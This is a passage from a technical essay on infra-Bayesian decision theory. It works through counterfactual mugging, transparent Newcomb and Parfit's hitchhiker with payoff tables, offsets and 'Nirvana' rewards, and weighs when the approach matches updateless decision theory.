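| "heads"/"heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails"/"heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, the agent learns nothing about which environment it is in, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. An agent that conditions in the ordinary way then expects 1 for saying "heads" in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and the reverse for saying "tails". Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although it preferred "tails" by 0.5 to 0.25 when planning.

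The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned on tails. It would have said "tails", which adds an offset of 0.5 to its expected payoff in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch keeps a weight of 1/2 in each environment, so the values are as follows.

| Word said on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
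| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. To renormalise, it subtracts 0.25 from both offsets and divides everything by 1/2. The offsets become 0.5 and 0, and the heads branch regains its full weight. The worst-case values become 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so "tails" still ranks higher.

The agent could break a tie by following its plan, but a small change to the example turns the tie into a preference for departing from the plan. Suppose REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that conditions in the ordinary way now strictly prefers "heads", which guarantees 0.1, to "tails", which guarantees 0. Before the toss, however, matching the coin was worth 0.3 in the worst case, and always saying "tails" was worth 0.5. With the offsets, "heads" and "tails" are worth 0.3 and 0.5 after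 the toss too.

Critics of offsets also have a fair complaint about this version. On heads, the infra-Bayesian agent could secure 0.1 by saying "heads", but it says a different word that might earn it nothing. Its guarantee concerns its expected payoff over both results of the toss. If it is in COPY, it gets nothing on heads but would have received 1 on tails. This won't reassure someone who thinks the tails branch is irrelevant once the coin has landed.

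The offsets also depend on what the agent would say on tails. Suppose it knows that it would foolishly say "heads" there. The offset for COPY falls to 0, while the one for REVERSE HEADS stays at 0.25. On heads, saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent should therefore say "heads". Its observation and the payoffs are the same as before, but the best answer has changed because the agent would answer differently on tails.

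### The consistency theorem and what it requires

Kosoy and Appel prove that this agreement between plan and act is general. Let h be the history the agent has observed, π its behaviour everywhere except after h, and σ a way of continuing after h. V(π, σ) is the worst-case value of the whole policy before any observation, and V_h(σ) is the value of the continuation after the update. The two are related by

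$$V(\pi,\sigma) = c + P \cdot V_h(\sigma).$$

Here c is the worst-case value of the policy if everything that follows h pays 0, and P is how much that value rises if everything that follows h pays 1 instead. Neither number depends on σ. So if P is above zero, continuations rank after the update exactly as the policies containing them ranked at the start, including ties. In the original COPY example, c is 0.25 and P is 0.5. Saying "tails" on heads has an updated value of 0.5, so the plan's value is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

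In the one-distribution case, P is the probability of the observation. In general, it measures how much events after h can change the worst case. If a hypothesis implies that nothing the agent does after h can change the worst case, P is zero and the agent cannot renormalise.

The theorem also requires the agent to use the same payoff function for the offset as for its choice, and to know its own policy in the branches that did not occur. This last condition is demanding because there can be too many branches to work through, as there would be for a chess player who had to value every position that might have arisen from a different opening, including their own replies there. As adamShimi points out, the update does not solve the problem of working out the payoff in unobserved branches. In the mugging, that payoff is easy to work out because the agent makes no choice on heads.

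Consistency also does not guarantee that the whole policy is good, because the theorem compares only policies that differ after h. In the COPY example, an agent that expects to say "heads" after either result has a worst-case value of 0.25. Changing only its answer after heads would lower this to 0, and changing only its answer after tails would leave it at 0.25. Neither change alone raises the value, but making both would raise it to 0.5. Choosing the whole policy at once solves this problem, as it does for Dai's first version of UDT. The update then ensures that the agent follows the chosen policy.

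The infra-Bayesian approach still differs from resolute choice, in which an agent does what it planned although its updated values favour something else. The infra-Bayesian agent's updated values favour the planned act, so it needs no separate rule about keeping plans. It also needn't have made a plan. Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin lands tails, but it can calculate the offset at that point if its initial hypotheses cover Omega's game. According to adamShimi, the advantage of having an update rule is that the agent can work out its acts as observations arrive and still do what an ideal advance commitment would have required.

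None of this forces the refuser to accept the earlier valuation. An infra-Bayesian can reply that Bayes' rule also ties present beliefs to past ones, so someone who sees no reason to respect a past valuation could also ask why today's probabilities should follow from yesterday's. The parallel is imperfect, because the refuser does derive its beliefs from its earlier ones and objects only to counting money from the other branch. The reply is more persuasive for someone designing a learning algorithm, because the usual guarantees for such algorithms concern expected performance as judged at the start, and an agent that later departs from its plan may lose them.

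### Writing Omega into the hypotheses

The environments in COPY and REVERSE HEADS respond to what the agent says. But in the mugging, Omega's gift on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, and an ordinary environment has no access to that. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore write a separate environment for each policy the predictor might expect, with the guess hard-coded. The mugging needs two. In the guess-pay environment, Omega expects the agent to pay, so the agent receives 10,000 on heads, while in the guess-refuse environment it receives nothing on heads. The agent's set contains both environments and their weighted averages, but only guess-pay and guess-refuse need checking.

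This isn't yet enough, because nothing so far connects the guess to the truth, so an agent that pays may be in the guess-refuse environment. Paying is worth half of −100, or −50, in that environment, and refusing is worth 0. In the guess-pay environment, paying is worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 5,000. The worst case is therefore −50 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent plans to refuse. It also refuses after tails, because the offsets reproduce its plan.

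The remedy is Nirvana, an imaginary outcome worth N that replaces the real one whenever the agent's act contradicts the hard-coded guess. Both contradictions occur on tails, since the agent has a choice only there. The four values before the toss are now as follows.

| Policy | Guess-pay environment | Guess-refuse environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | −50 + 5,000 = 4,950 | N/2 | the lower of 4,950 and N/2 |
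| refuse | 5,000 + N/2 | 0 | 0 |

When the Nirvana reward N is large, the worst environment for each policy is the one where Omega has guessed correctly. Paying is then worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, the same values UDT assigns. The agent never expects to reach Nirvana. The reward only has to be high enough that an environment where Omega guesses wrong is never the worst one.

When the coin lands tails, the agent restricts each environment to the tails branch, which has a weight of 1/2 in both. It moves the value of the heads branch into the offsets, which become 5,000 in the guess-pay environment and 0 in the guess-refuse environment. Paying is worth −50 + 5,000 in the first environment and N/2 in the second, while refusing is worth N/2 + 5,000 in the first and 0 in the second. These four values are the same as before the toss, so the agent pays.

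Renormalisation doubles these values. The lower offset is already 0, so the agent subtracts nothing and divides by 1/2. If N is large enough, paying is now worth 9,900 and refusing is worth 0. The agent does not expect to receive this 9,900, which is the 10,000 credited from the heads branch minus the 100 it is about to hand over.

Removing each device in turn shows that the agent needs both. The next table gives the worst-case values after tails, with N = 10,000. Where there are offsets, the values are given before renormalisation.

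| How the agent evaluates its choice on tails | Pay | Refuse | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary conditioning, no Nirvana | −100 | 0 | refuses |
| ordinary conditioning, with Nirvana | −100 | 0 | refuses |
| offsets, no Nirvana | −50 | 0 | refuses |
| offsets, with Nirvana | 4,950 | 0 | pays |

In the second row, Nirvana makes Omega's guess match the agent's act, but the agent has dropped the heads branch, where a correct guess would have been worth something. This agent resembles an evidential agent that is certain Omega never errs. In the third row, by contrast, the agent remembers the heads branch but believes that, whatever it does, the worst environment is the one with the guess "refuse".

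In this encoding, Grünwald and Halpern's bookie also has a choice to make. The agent still has no doubt about the coin's probabilities, but its set now contains two environments, and the bookie chooses between them by picking Omega's guess. Nirvana makes a wrong guess unattractive to the bookie, and the offset ensures that the agent keeps responding to a choice the bookie made before the toss. The uncertainty about the guess comes from the encoding, since in the original problem each policy determines what Omega will predict.

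### How much Nirvana, and how often a wrong guess shows

Diffractor and Vanessa consider two sizes for Nirvana. An infinite reward handles the widest range of problems, while a reward equal to the highest ordinary reward received forever handles fewer problems but fits better with learning theory. In a single round of the mugging, the finite version sets N to the top payoff of 10,000. A payer in the guess-refuse environment then gets N/2 = 5,000. This is more than the full updateless value of 4,950, so the guess-pay environment remains the worst case for a payer, and the agent recovers that value.

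The exact threshold is N = 9,900. Below it, the agent undervalues the policy of paying. If Nirvana were worth 1,000, for example, paying would have a worst-case value of 500. The agent still pays whenever N is above zero, because refusing has a worst-case value of 0. In other problems, the required value of Nirvana depends on how likely a wrong guess is to be revealed.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent contradicts a wrong guess with probability 1/2. An agent that would pay, placed in the guess-refuse environment, sees tails half the time and pays, contradicting the guess. An agent that would refuse likewise contradicts the guess in the guess-pay environment when the coin lands tails. Because a wrong guess is contradicted with positive probability, the mugging is pseudocausal, which roughly means that the environment does not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability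 zero.

Suppose instead that the coin always landed heads, and Omega still gave 10,000 only to agents that would have paid on tails. UDT would value a payer at 10,000. But in the guess-refuse environment, a payer would receive nothing and could never prove Omega wrong, so its worst case would be 0 even if Nirvana were infinite. Paying and refusing would therefore tie. The encoding depends on a real possibility that the agent will be asked for the 100.

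Nirvana also requires the agent's policies to be deterministic. Suppose N were 1,000,000 and the agent could respond to tails by tossing its own coin and paying half the time. In the guess-refuse environment, it would contradict the guess whenever it paid, which would happen with an overall probability of 1/4 and give an expected payoff of 250,000. In the guess-pay environment, it would contradict the guess whenever it refused, and its expected payoff would be 254,975. The agent would therefore prefer randomizing to always paying, although the mugging doesn't offer such sums. Even with N at 10,000, paying with a probability of 0.995 would have a worst-case value of 4,975, slightly above the true value of always paying, 4,950.

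Diffractor and Vanessa give this failure, in its infinite-reward form, as one reason for allowing only deterministic policies. Their other reason is that an agent embedded in the world may not have a source of randomness that nothing else can observe. An agent can still randomize by consulting a random number generator, which counts as part of the environment. The agent's hypotheses can allow for the generator being biased or read by a predictor.

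### The same calculation in losses

Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* reaches the same answer with no reward for contradicting Omega. Gelb gives each outcome a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent minimises its highest expected loss. Gelb also swaps the sides of the coin, so Omega asks for the money on heads. Receiving 10,000 has a loss of 0, losing 100 has a loss of 1, and neither gaining nor losing money has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990.

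Gelb's hypotheses consist of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total probability may be less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction. Omega's guess is part of the hidden state of the environment, and the agent begins with no probabilities for the possible guesses. If the agent acts as Omega guessed, the state changes in the usual way. If it acts otherwise, the process stops and the probability of that branch disappears, so the branch adds nothing to the expected loss.

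Each reward equals 10,000 minus 10,100 times the corresponding loss. The four combinations of policy and guess give the following results.

| Policy | Omega's guess | Expected loss | Converted to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | 0.5 | 4,950 |
| pay | refuse | 0.495 | 5,000 |
| refuse | pay | 0 | 10,000 |
| refuse | refuse | 0.990 | 0 |

The highest loss is 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays. The rewards in the last column equal those of the two hard-coded environments when N is 10,000. The best available outcome has a loss of zero, so a contradiction that adds no loss has the same effect as one that brings that outcome. Nirvana at the top payoff and the missing probability therefore describe the same calculation. Gelb's description has the advantage of not needing an imaginary prize, since it treats a wrong guess by a perfect predictor as impossible.

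Gelb's calculation evaluates whole policies and doesn't include an update. It shows that the agent should plan to pay, but the agent still needs the offset to follow that plan after seeing the coin.

Aryal and colleagues built a working agent, but their experiment doesn't test that last step either. They ran the agent on ordinary Newcomb's problem with a closed box, using prizes of 1 and 10 and a predictor of varying accuracy. The agent took one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy for those prizes. But they gave it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and let its hypothesis depend directly on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and did not revise its beliefs about the game. The test is evidence that an infra-Bayesian agent can choose well among policies when a predictor responds to them. The support for payment after tails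 comes from the theorem and the arithmetic above.

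## Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor

In counterfactual mugging, the infra-Bayesian agent matches UDT because the coin flip leaves it a 50% chance to disprove a wrong prediction by Omega. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the agent has no such chance. If Omega wrongly expects it to take both boxes on seeing box B full, Omega leaves B empty, so the agent can't show that it would have taken only B.

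The agent's choice depends on how its hypotheses describe Omega. With a policy-level hypothesis, which maps each policy directly to the histories it would produce, the agent takes only B when B is full and earns 100, as UDT does. With hard-coded environments and Nirvana, it is indifferent between taking one box and two, and is guaranteed only 1.

As before, box A holds 1 and box B holds 100 when full. A policy's name lists the act on seeing B empty, then the act on seeing B full.

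### A hypothesis about whole policies

In an ordinary environment, the chances of the next observation depend on what the agent has done so far. Kosoy and Appel also define environments in which those chances depend on the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Omega's game is one of these. Let S be a set of such environments, and let π·e be the distribution over histories when an agent follows policy π in environment e. The policy-level hypothesis Θ assigns to each policy π the set containing π·e for every e in S and all weighted averages of these distributions.

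Kosoy and Appel's "Maximin UDT" theorem states that this construction always yields a legitimate infra-Bayesian hypothesis, and that for every utility function U

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{e \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\cdot e}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[U].$$

The left side is UDT's procedure with the prior replaced by a worst case over S, and the right side is what the infra-Bayesian agent does. The equation is unsurprising, since averaging distributions cannot lower the worst case. The harder part of the proof is showing that Θ meets the theory's other requirements, so that the agent can update on observations and still agree with its plan.

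The theorem requires that very late parts of the policy have little influence on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this allows Omega to fill the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box forever, because then a change of behaviour in the arbitrarily distant future would alter what the agent sees today. A single round of transparent Newcomb easily meets the requirement.

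If S contains only one environment, that environment is the worst case, and both sides of the equation reduce to ordinary UDT. Transparent Newcomb has only one environment. Each policy leads to a single history, so the agent ranks the four policies as UDT does, including the tie for best, and plans to take only box B when it sees that B is full.

The agent also takes only B when it sees that B is full. Suppose it would take both boxes if it saw B empty. If it takes only B, it is following two/one, whose single history fits the observation and pays 100. If it takes both, it is following two/two, whose only history has an empty B. The update removes that history and moves its payoff of 1 into the offset. The agent therefore values taking only B at 100 and taking both boxes at 1. It can see 101 in the boxes, but its hypothesis contains no history in which an agent takes both when B is full.

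The agent has no guidance on what to do if it sees that box B is empty. If it would take only B on seeing it full, its hypothesis implies that B is full, so nothing it does with an empty box can change its worst-case value of 100. The update on seeing B empty is then undefined, because there is nothing to renormalise. UDT has the same gap, since the policies one/one and two/one differ only in what the agent does when B is empty and therefore tie.

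Aryal and colleagues built a working agent that uses a policy-level hypothesis. They report that it plays optimally in Newcomb's problem with a closed box, in a coordination game, and in Death in Damascus, where a predictor waits for the agent in whichever city it expects the agent to choose. They did not test transparent boxes, but the theorem implies that an agent built this way would take one box there too.

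This success does not depend on imprecise probability, since each policy has only one distribution. The agent also shares an unsolved problem with UDT, because someone must first supply the map from policies to outcomes. Kosoy and Appel admit that analysing the problems this way is cheating in a sense, as it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

### Four hard-coded environments

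The alternative is to build the hypothesis from ordinary environments, as in the mugging. Omega could expect any of four policies, so there are four environments, each with one guess fixed in advance. B is full if the guess is one/one or two/one, and empty if it is one/two or two/two. Whenever the agent's act contradicts the guess, the agent goes to Nirvana, which here has infinite value.

Each row of the table gives the agent's actual policy, and each column gives the guess.

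| Agent's policy | Guess one/one (B full) | Guess one/two (B empty) | Guess two/one (B full) | Guess two/two (B empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 100 | 0 | 100 | Nirvana | 0 |
| one/two | Nirvana | 0 | Nirvana | Nirvana | 0 |
| two/one | 100 | Nirvana | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| two/two | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The problem is in the row for two/one. This agent would take one box if it saw a full B, so a perfect predictor would fill B. In the last column, however, Omega's guess is two/two, so it leaves B empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as the guess implies, and collects 1. The guess is wrong about what the agent would do with a full B, but the agent never sees one, so nothing it does contradicts the guess and it doesn't reach Nirvana. Similarly, one/one can get 0 when the guess is one/two.

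Two/one and two/two therefore tie at 1. When B is empty, the agent strictly prefers taking both boxes, while UDT allows either choice. When B is full, the agent has no preference, while UDT requires taking only B. UDT's best policy has an expected payoff of 100, but this agent can guarantee itself only 1.

Making Nirvana more valuable cannot help, since it is already infinite. Nirvana also has no effect on the worst cases here. If the agent instead received the real payoff in each Nirvana cell (101 for taking both boxes when B is full, 1 for taking both when B is empty, 0 for taking only an empty B), the worst cases would still be 0, 0, 1 and 1. In the mugging, by contrast, Nirvana raised the worst-case value of paying from −50 to 4,950.

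The policy-level hypothesis describes an Omega that is never wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, while the hard-coded environments describe an Omega that is never observed to be wrong, which is a weaker property. An Omega with only the weaker property could leave box B empty even if the agent knows it would have left box A alone, so a guarantee of 1 is correct against it. In the problem as Drescher posed it, however, the predictor is never wrong.

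### Seeing the full box does not help

The tie remains after the agent sees that B is full. Two of the four environments then look impossible, but the offsets preserve the agent's earlier ranking.

An agent that would take both boxes if B were empty sees that B is full. This observation had probability 1 in the environments with the guesses one/one and two/one, so they keep their full weight and have an offset of 0. It had probability 0 in the environment with the guess two/two, so that environment's weight falls to 0. Its offset is 1, which is what the agent would have earned if B had been empty. In the environment with the guess one/two, the agent would have gone to Nirvana. The offset there is infinite, so that environment can never be the worst and drops out of the calculation. The values before renormalisation are as follows.

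| Act on seeing B full | Guess one/one | Guess two/one | Guess two/two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| take both | Nirvana | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Both acts are worth 1, and renormalisation rescales both values equally. The agent sees a full box, yet an environment in which the box is empty determines the value of both its options. Remembering the branch that did not occur gave the agent its reason to pay in the mugging, but here it makes the agent's act seem not to matter.

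Dropping the offsets would make things worse. An agent that conditioned in the ordinary way would keep only the two environments in which B is full. In each of them, taking both boxes contradicts the guess, so the agent would take both, expecting Nirvana with certainty. Conditioning this way on the full box violates Kosoy and Appel's requirement that every hypothesis leave the agent at least one Nirvana-free possibility, whatever its policy, which they impose so that the agent does not pursue a reward it will never receive.

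### Breaking the tie

If an agent breaks the tie in favour of two/one, the real Omega foresees that it will take one box and fills B, so the agent gets 100 although it had counted on only 1. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of two/two gets 1. Both have followed the worst-case rule correctly, and the rule gives no reason to prefer two/one.

The obvious tie-breaking rules don't reliably pick the right policy. Many people would break a tie by dominance, choosing the policy that is at least as good in every column and better in some. In the four-by-four table, two/two dominates two/one because it has Nirvana where two/one has 100. A rule that excluded the Nirvana cells and ranked policies by their best remaining payoff would choose two/one, which has 100 where two/two has 1. But this rule adds a preference that doesn't come from the agent's hypotheses or its decision rule.

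Even this remedy fails if the game changes slightly. Suppose that, before the agent sees the boxes, someone offers it 2 to walk away. No policy for playing has a worst case above 1, so the agent accepts. A UDT agent would turn down any offer below 100. The two agents value the game differently, which the tie obscured, and by accepting 2 the first agent ends up with 98 less than the UDT agent.

Gelb's version of the encoding, in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, has the same tie without using Nirvana. The prizes are 1,000 and 1,000,000, and an act that contradicts the guess reduces the probability of that branch to zero. A million has a loss of 0, a thousand a loss of 0.999, and nothing a loss of 1. The highest expected loss is 0.999 for two/one and two/two, which take both boxes when B is empty, and 1 for the two policies that take one box when B is empty. In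 the original problem, one/one and two/one both have a loss of 0. Gelb notes that an agent can take either one box or two when B is full and still do as well as this encoding allows, and that it will learn to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

### Pseudocausality

Transparent Newcomb lacks pseudocausality, a property that Kosoy and Appel define for policy-level hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis lists a distribution over histories under policy f, and policy g would act the same way as f throughout every history with positive probability under that distribution. The hypothesis is pseudocausal if, in all such cases, it also lists the distribution under g. Since f and g differ only in situations that have probability zero under this distribution, an environment that does not depend on such situations must allow the same distribution for both.

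Transparent Newcomb breaks this rule. The history in which B is empty and the agent takes both boxes appears only under two/two. An agent following two/one would also take both boxes if B were empty, so a pseudocausal hypothesis would have to list that history under two/one too. Likewise, it would have to list the history in which the agent takes only the empty B under one/one as well as one/two.

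Adding these two histories to the policy-level hypothesis lowers the value of two/one from 100 to 1 and the value of one/one from 100 to 0. The four values become 0, 0, 1 and 1, as in the table of hard-coded environments. Building the hypothesis out of ordinary environments effectively adds the missing histories, whether or not the problem allows them.

A perfect predictor alone does not cause the failure. With a closed box, the agent always faces the choice that Omega predicted, so a wrong prediction is always exposed. In the mugging, it is exposed half the time. According to Kosoy and Appel, the difficulty arises when the agent must make a good situation worse for that situation to be possible at all, but not when it must make a bad situation worse to prevent it. A full box B is a good situation, and the agent can see it only if it would then give up the 1 in box A.

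Gelb also illustrates the harmless case with a reversed version of the game, in which a perfect Omega leaves B empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. With prizes of 1 in box A and 100 in box B, the best policy is one/two. An agent with this policy would make a bad situation worse by turning down the 1 in box A if B were empty. This prevents B from ever being empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 101.

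Suppose Omega wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes when B is empty. Omega then leaves B empty, which puts the agent in the situation the prediction was about, and the agent contradicts the prediction by taking only B. With hard-coded environments and Nirvana, the worst-case values below equal the values that UDT assigns.

| Policy (on empty/on full) | Worst case in the reversed game | UDT's value in the reversed game |
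|---|---|---|
| one/one | 100 | 100 |
| one/two | 101 | 101 |
| two/one | 1 | 1 |
| two/two | 1 | 1 |

Two definitions of pseudocausality also classify the reversed game differently. Under Gelb's definition, which takes payoffs into account, a problem is pseudocausal if there is an optimal policy f\* such that any policy whose possible histories all agree with f\* is also optimal. In the original game, neither optimal policy can serve as f\*. Two/one is ruled out by two/two, whose possible histories all agree with it but which earns only 1. One/one is ruled out in the same way by one/two, which earns 0.

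The reversed game passes Gelb's test, because no other policy produces a history that agrees with one/two. It fails Kosoy and Appel's stricter condition. An agent following two/two would take both boxes from a full B, just as one/two does, so their condition would list that history under two/two, although Omega never lets it happen. The extra history pays 101, so it cannot lower the worst case for two/two.

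### When the encoding gives the right answer

Gelb proves that an agent can rely on the encoding with vanishing probabilities if the problem is pseudocausal in Gelb's sense and the agent plays it repeatedly, discounting future rounds less and less. The lowest worst-case loss the agent can achieve in the encoded problem then approaches the lowest expected loss in the original. Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the encoded problem in this limit also becomes optimal for the original.

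The proof bounds how much probability remains after wrong guesses that harm the agent. Suppose the agent follows a suitable optimal policy in every round. By pseudocausality, if a wrong guess would push the agent's loss in a round above the optimal level, the agent has some chance of contradicting it. Since there are finitely many cases to check, there is a number α below 1 such that at most a fraction α of the probability remains after each harmful round, and at most α^m after m of them. After many harmful rounds, the remaining probability is therefore too small to cause much loss, and a few harmful rounds hardly affect an average over a long future.

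In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, that fraction is 1. An agent following two/one can meet the guess two/two in every round, find B empty every time, and never contradict the guess. Repetition therefore does not help the agent, because all of the probability and all of the loss remain.

The theorem shows that pseudocausality is sufficient for the encoding to be correct, but not that it is necessary, so the encoding could happen to be correct for a problem that lacks it. Gelb's calculation shows that the encoding fails for transparent Newcomb, since the best achievable loss is 0.999 in the encoded problem and 0 in the original.

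### Does the theory solve the paradoxes?

In a March 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, naming Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. A few sentences later, Kosoy narrowed the claim to "at least a very large class of those problems". Only the narrower claim is accurate for agents that reason with hard-coded environments. Kosoy and Appel had already identified transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor as an exception.

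The broader statement is defensible if the agent may use policy-level hypotheses, since the Maximin UDT theorem also covers the perfect predictor. But the reason Kosoy gave in the interview then no longer supports it. Kosoy argued that an agent cannot fully predict something that is predicting it, so it cannot describe Omega's behaviour exactly, and a theory made for worlds too complex to describe should therefore handle Omega. This is a good reason to be uncertain about Omega's guess and plan for the worst one, as the agent with hard-coded environments does. An agent with a single policy-level environment has no such uncertainty, because its hypothesis already includes Omega's response to every policy.

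A sharper criticism of Nirvana is that the theorist picks out the cases that ought to be impossible, assigns them infinite value by hand, and then relies on the worst-case rule to ignore them. It would be simpler to exclude those cases at the start. The critic argues that the infinite reward therefore adds nothing to our understanding of Newcomb's problem, since the apparent solution follows from the theorist's choice of which cases to exclude. The critic sees transparent Newcomb as confirmation, because the agent has proof that Omega expects it to take one box when B is full, may have proof of the opposite when B is empty, and is only made by Nirvana to conform to whichever prediction the environment already contains.

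Kosoy's technical reply is that the theory can do without Nirvana by letting the probability of a contradictory branch vanish, as in Gelb's encoding. This is close to the crossing-out that the critic asked for, and it resolves the complaint about an imaginary prize. Appel later found that Nirvana need not be an extra assumption. It appears automatically when one takes a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent's policy, and converts it in the most direct way into a hypothesis that takes the policy as an input.

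Neither reply changes the answer in transparent Newcomb. Gelb's agent has no Nirvana and is still indifferent about the full box, so the critic is right that infinite rewards don't fully explain the failure. It comes from a rule that excludes a case only when the agent's act contradicts the guess. The rule therefore keeps every case where the guess is wrong but the agent has no chance to contradict it.

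The charge that the method only returns what the theorist put in is less convincing for counterfactual mugging. The theorist specifies what each act pays under each guess and excludes contradictions, but doesn't specify that payers receive 10,000. The agent infers this because the only guess that can hurt a payer is the correct one. The charge applies better to a policy-level hypothesis, where the theorist writes down the outcome of every policy and the agent only has to pick the largest.

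Crossing out cases by hand would work in transparent Newcomb if one crossed out every cell in which the guess differs from the agent's policy. This would leave only the diagonal of the four-by-four table, whose values of 100, 0, 100 and 1 match UDT's. But to justify removing the cell where an agent following two/one meets the guess two/two, the theorist must appeal to what that agent would do with a full box. The agent never sees a full box in that cell, and nothing it does or observes there shows what it would do with one. Kosoy has since argued, based on what an agent could learn from experience, that we should not expect an agent to succeed in problems of this kind.

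## Transparent Newcomb with a predictor that sometimes errs

With a perfect Omega, an agent that reasons with hard-coded environments can guarantee itself only 1 in transparent Newcomb, because an empty box B can keep it from exposing a wrong guess. If Omega sometimes fills B by mistake, the agent has a chance to expose it. Any nonzero chance is enough if Nirvana is infinite, and the agent then takes only B when it sees that B is full, as UDT does. A finite Nirvana must be large enough to make up for how rarely Omega errs.

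### Infinite Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel describe the noisy game in *Belief functions and decision theory*. With probability e, Omega mistakenly leaves B empty for an agent that would take one box on seeing B full, or fills B for an agent that would take two. As before, box A holds 1 and a full box B holds 100. If Omega's guess matches the agent's policy, the four policies have these values.

| Policy (on empty/on full) | Value | Value at e = 0.01 |
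|---|---|---|
| one/one | 100 − 100e | 99.00 |
| one/two | 101e | 1.01 |
| two/one | 100 − 99e | 99.01 |
| two/two | 1 + 100e | 2.00 |

UDT now has a single best policy, two/one. With a perfect Omega, it was indifferent about what to do when B was empty, because one-boxers never saw an empty B. Now they sometimes do, and taking both boxes then gets them 1 instead of nothing. Two/one is better than two/two whenever e is below 99/199, or about 0.497, so Omega only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

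The agent with hard-coded environments reaches the same values. In each of its four environments, B is sometimes full and sometimes empty. Any two different policies prescribe different acts in at least one of these situations, so an agent whose policy differs from Omega's guess has some chance of contradicting it and receiving an infinite reward. That chance makes the agent's expected reward infinite, so the worst environment for each policy is the one in which Omega guessed correctly.

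The agent still needs its offsets when it sees the full box. Suppose that e is 0.01 and that it would take both boxes if B were empty. The environment with the guess two/one keeps a weight of 0.99 and has an offset of 0.01. The environment with the guess two/two keeps a weight of 0.01 and has an offset of 0.99. (The other two have infinite offsets and drop out.)

| Act on seeing B full | Guess two/one | Guess two/two | Worst case |
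|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | 99 + 0.01 = 99.01 | Nirvana | 99.01 |
| take both | Nirvana | 1.01 + 0.99 = 2.00 | 2.00 |

An agent that conditions in the ordinary way ignores how unlikely a full box was under the guess two/two. The worst case for each choice is a correct guess, where the agent expects 100 from taking only B and 101 from taking both, so it takes both.

### How large a finite Nirvana must be

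Suppose instead that Nirvana pays a finite amount N in place of the real outcome. The environment with the guess two/two may then be the worst one for an agent following two/one. B is empty there with probability 1 − e, and the agent collects 1. With probability e, B is full and the agent contradicts the guess by taking only B. Its worst-case value is therefore

$$\underline{V}(\text{two/one}) = \min\{\,100 - 99e,\;\; (1-e) + eN\,\}.$$

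For N of at least 101, two/two is still worth 1 + 100e. If N is exactly 101, the highest sum anyone can win, the second term above also equals 1 + 100e, so the two policies tie for every e below 99/199, as they did with a perfect predictor. At e = 0.01, both are worth 2.00. They tie because the one-boxer's Nirvana payoff equals what a two-boxer actually collects when Omega fills the box by mistake.

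Any N above 101 breaks the tie in the right direction, but the agent may still greatly undervalue the game. With N at 201 and e at 0.01, two/one is worth 3.00 and two/two is worth 2.00. The agent would take one box, but it would also accept 4 to walk away from a game worth 99.01. To value two/one correctly, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{99}{e} - 98,$$

which is 9,802 when e is 0.01. Nirvana has to make up for what a wrong guess costs the agent, and the agent reaches it only when it can contradict the guess. In the mugging, it can do so half the time, so a Nirvana worth the top payoff is enough.

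Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival, when paying no longer benefits them. Appel assigns a utility of 0.5 to surviving without paying, 0.4 to surviving and paying, and 0 to dying. The driver rescues 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would not, so a policy of paying has an expected utility of 0.396 and a policy of refusing has 0.005.

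These are the values with hard-coded guesses once the hitchhiker is in the city. They are not renormalised, and the offsets are 0 because dying is worth 0.

| Policy | Driver expects payment | Driver expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01N |
| refuse | 0.99N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

With N at 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, which are the correct values. With N at 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01. The hitchhiker still pays, but Appel thinks the narrow margin suggests that small changes to the problem would produce wrong choices. Suppose the hitchhiker could instead try to walk out of the desert, with a 4% chance of surviving and keeping the money. Walking is worth 0.02, so the hitchhiker with N at 1 walks and gives up a ride worth 0.396.

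### The case for a finite reward

These examples make infinite Nirvana seem the obvious choice, and Kosoy and Appel used it at first. Even then, they thought a finite Nirvana would make the mathematics cleaner.

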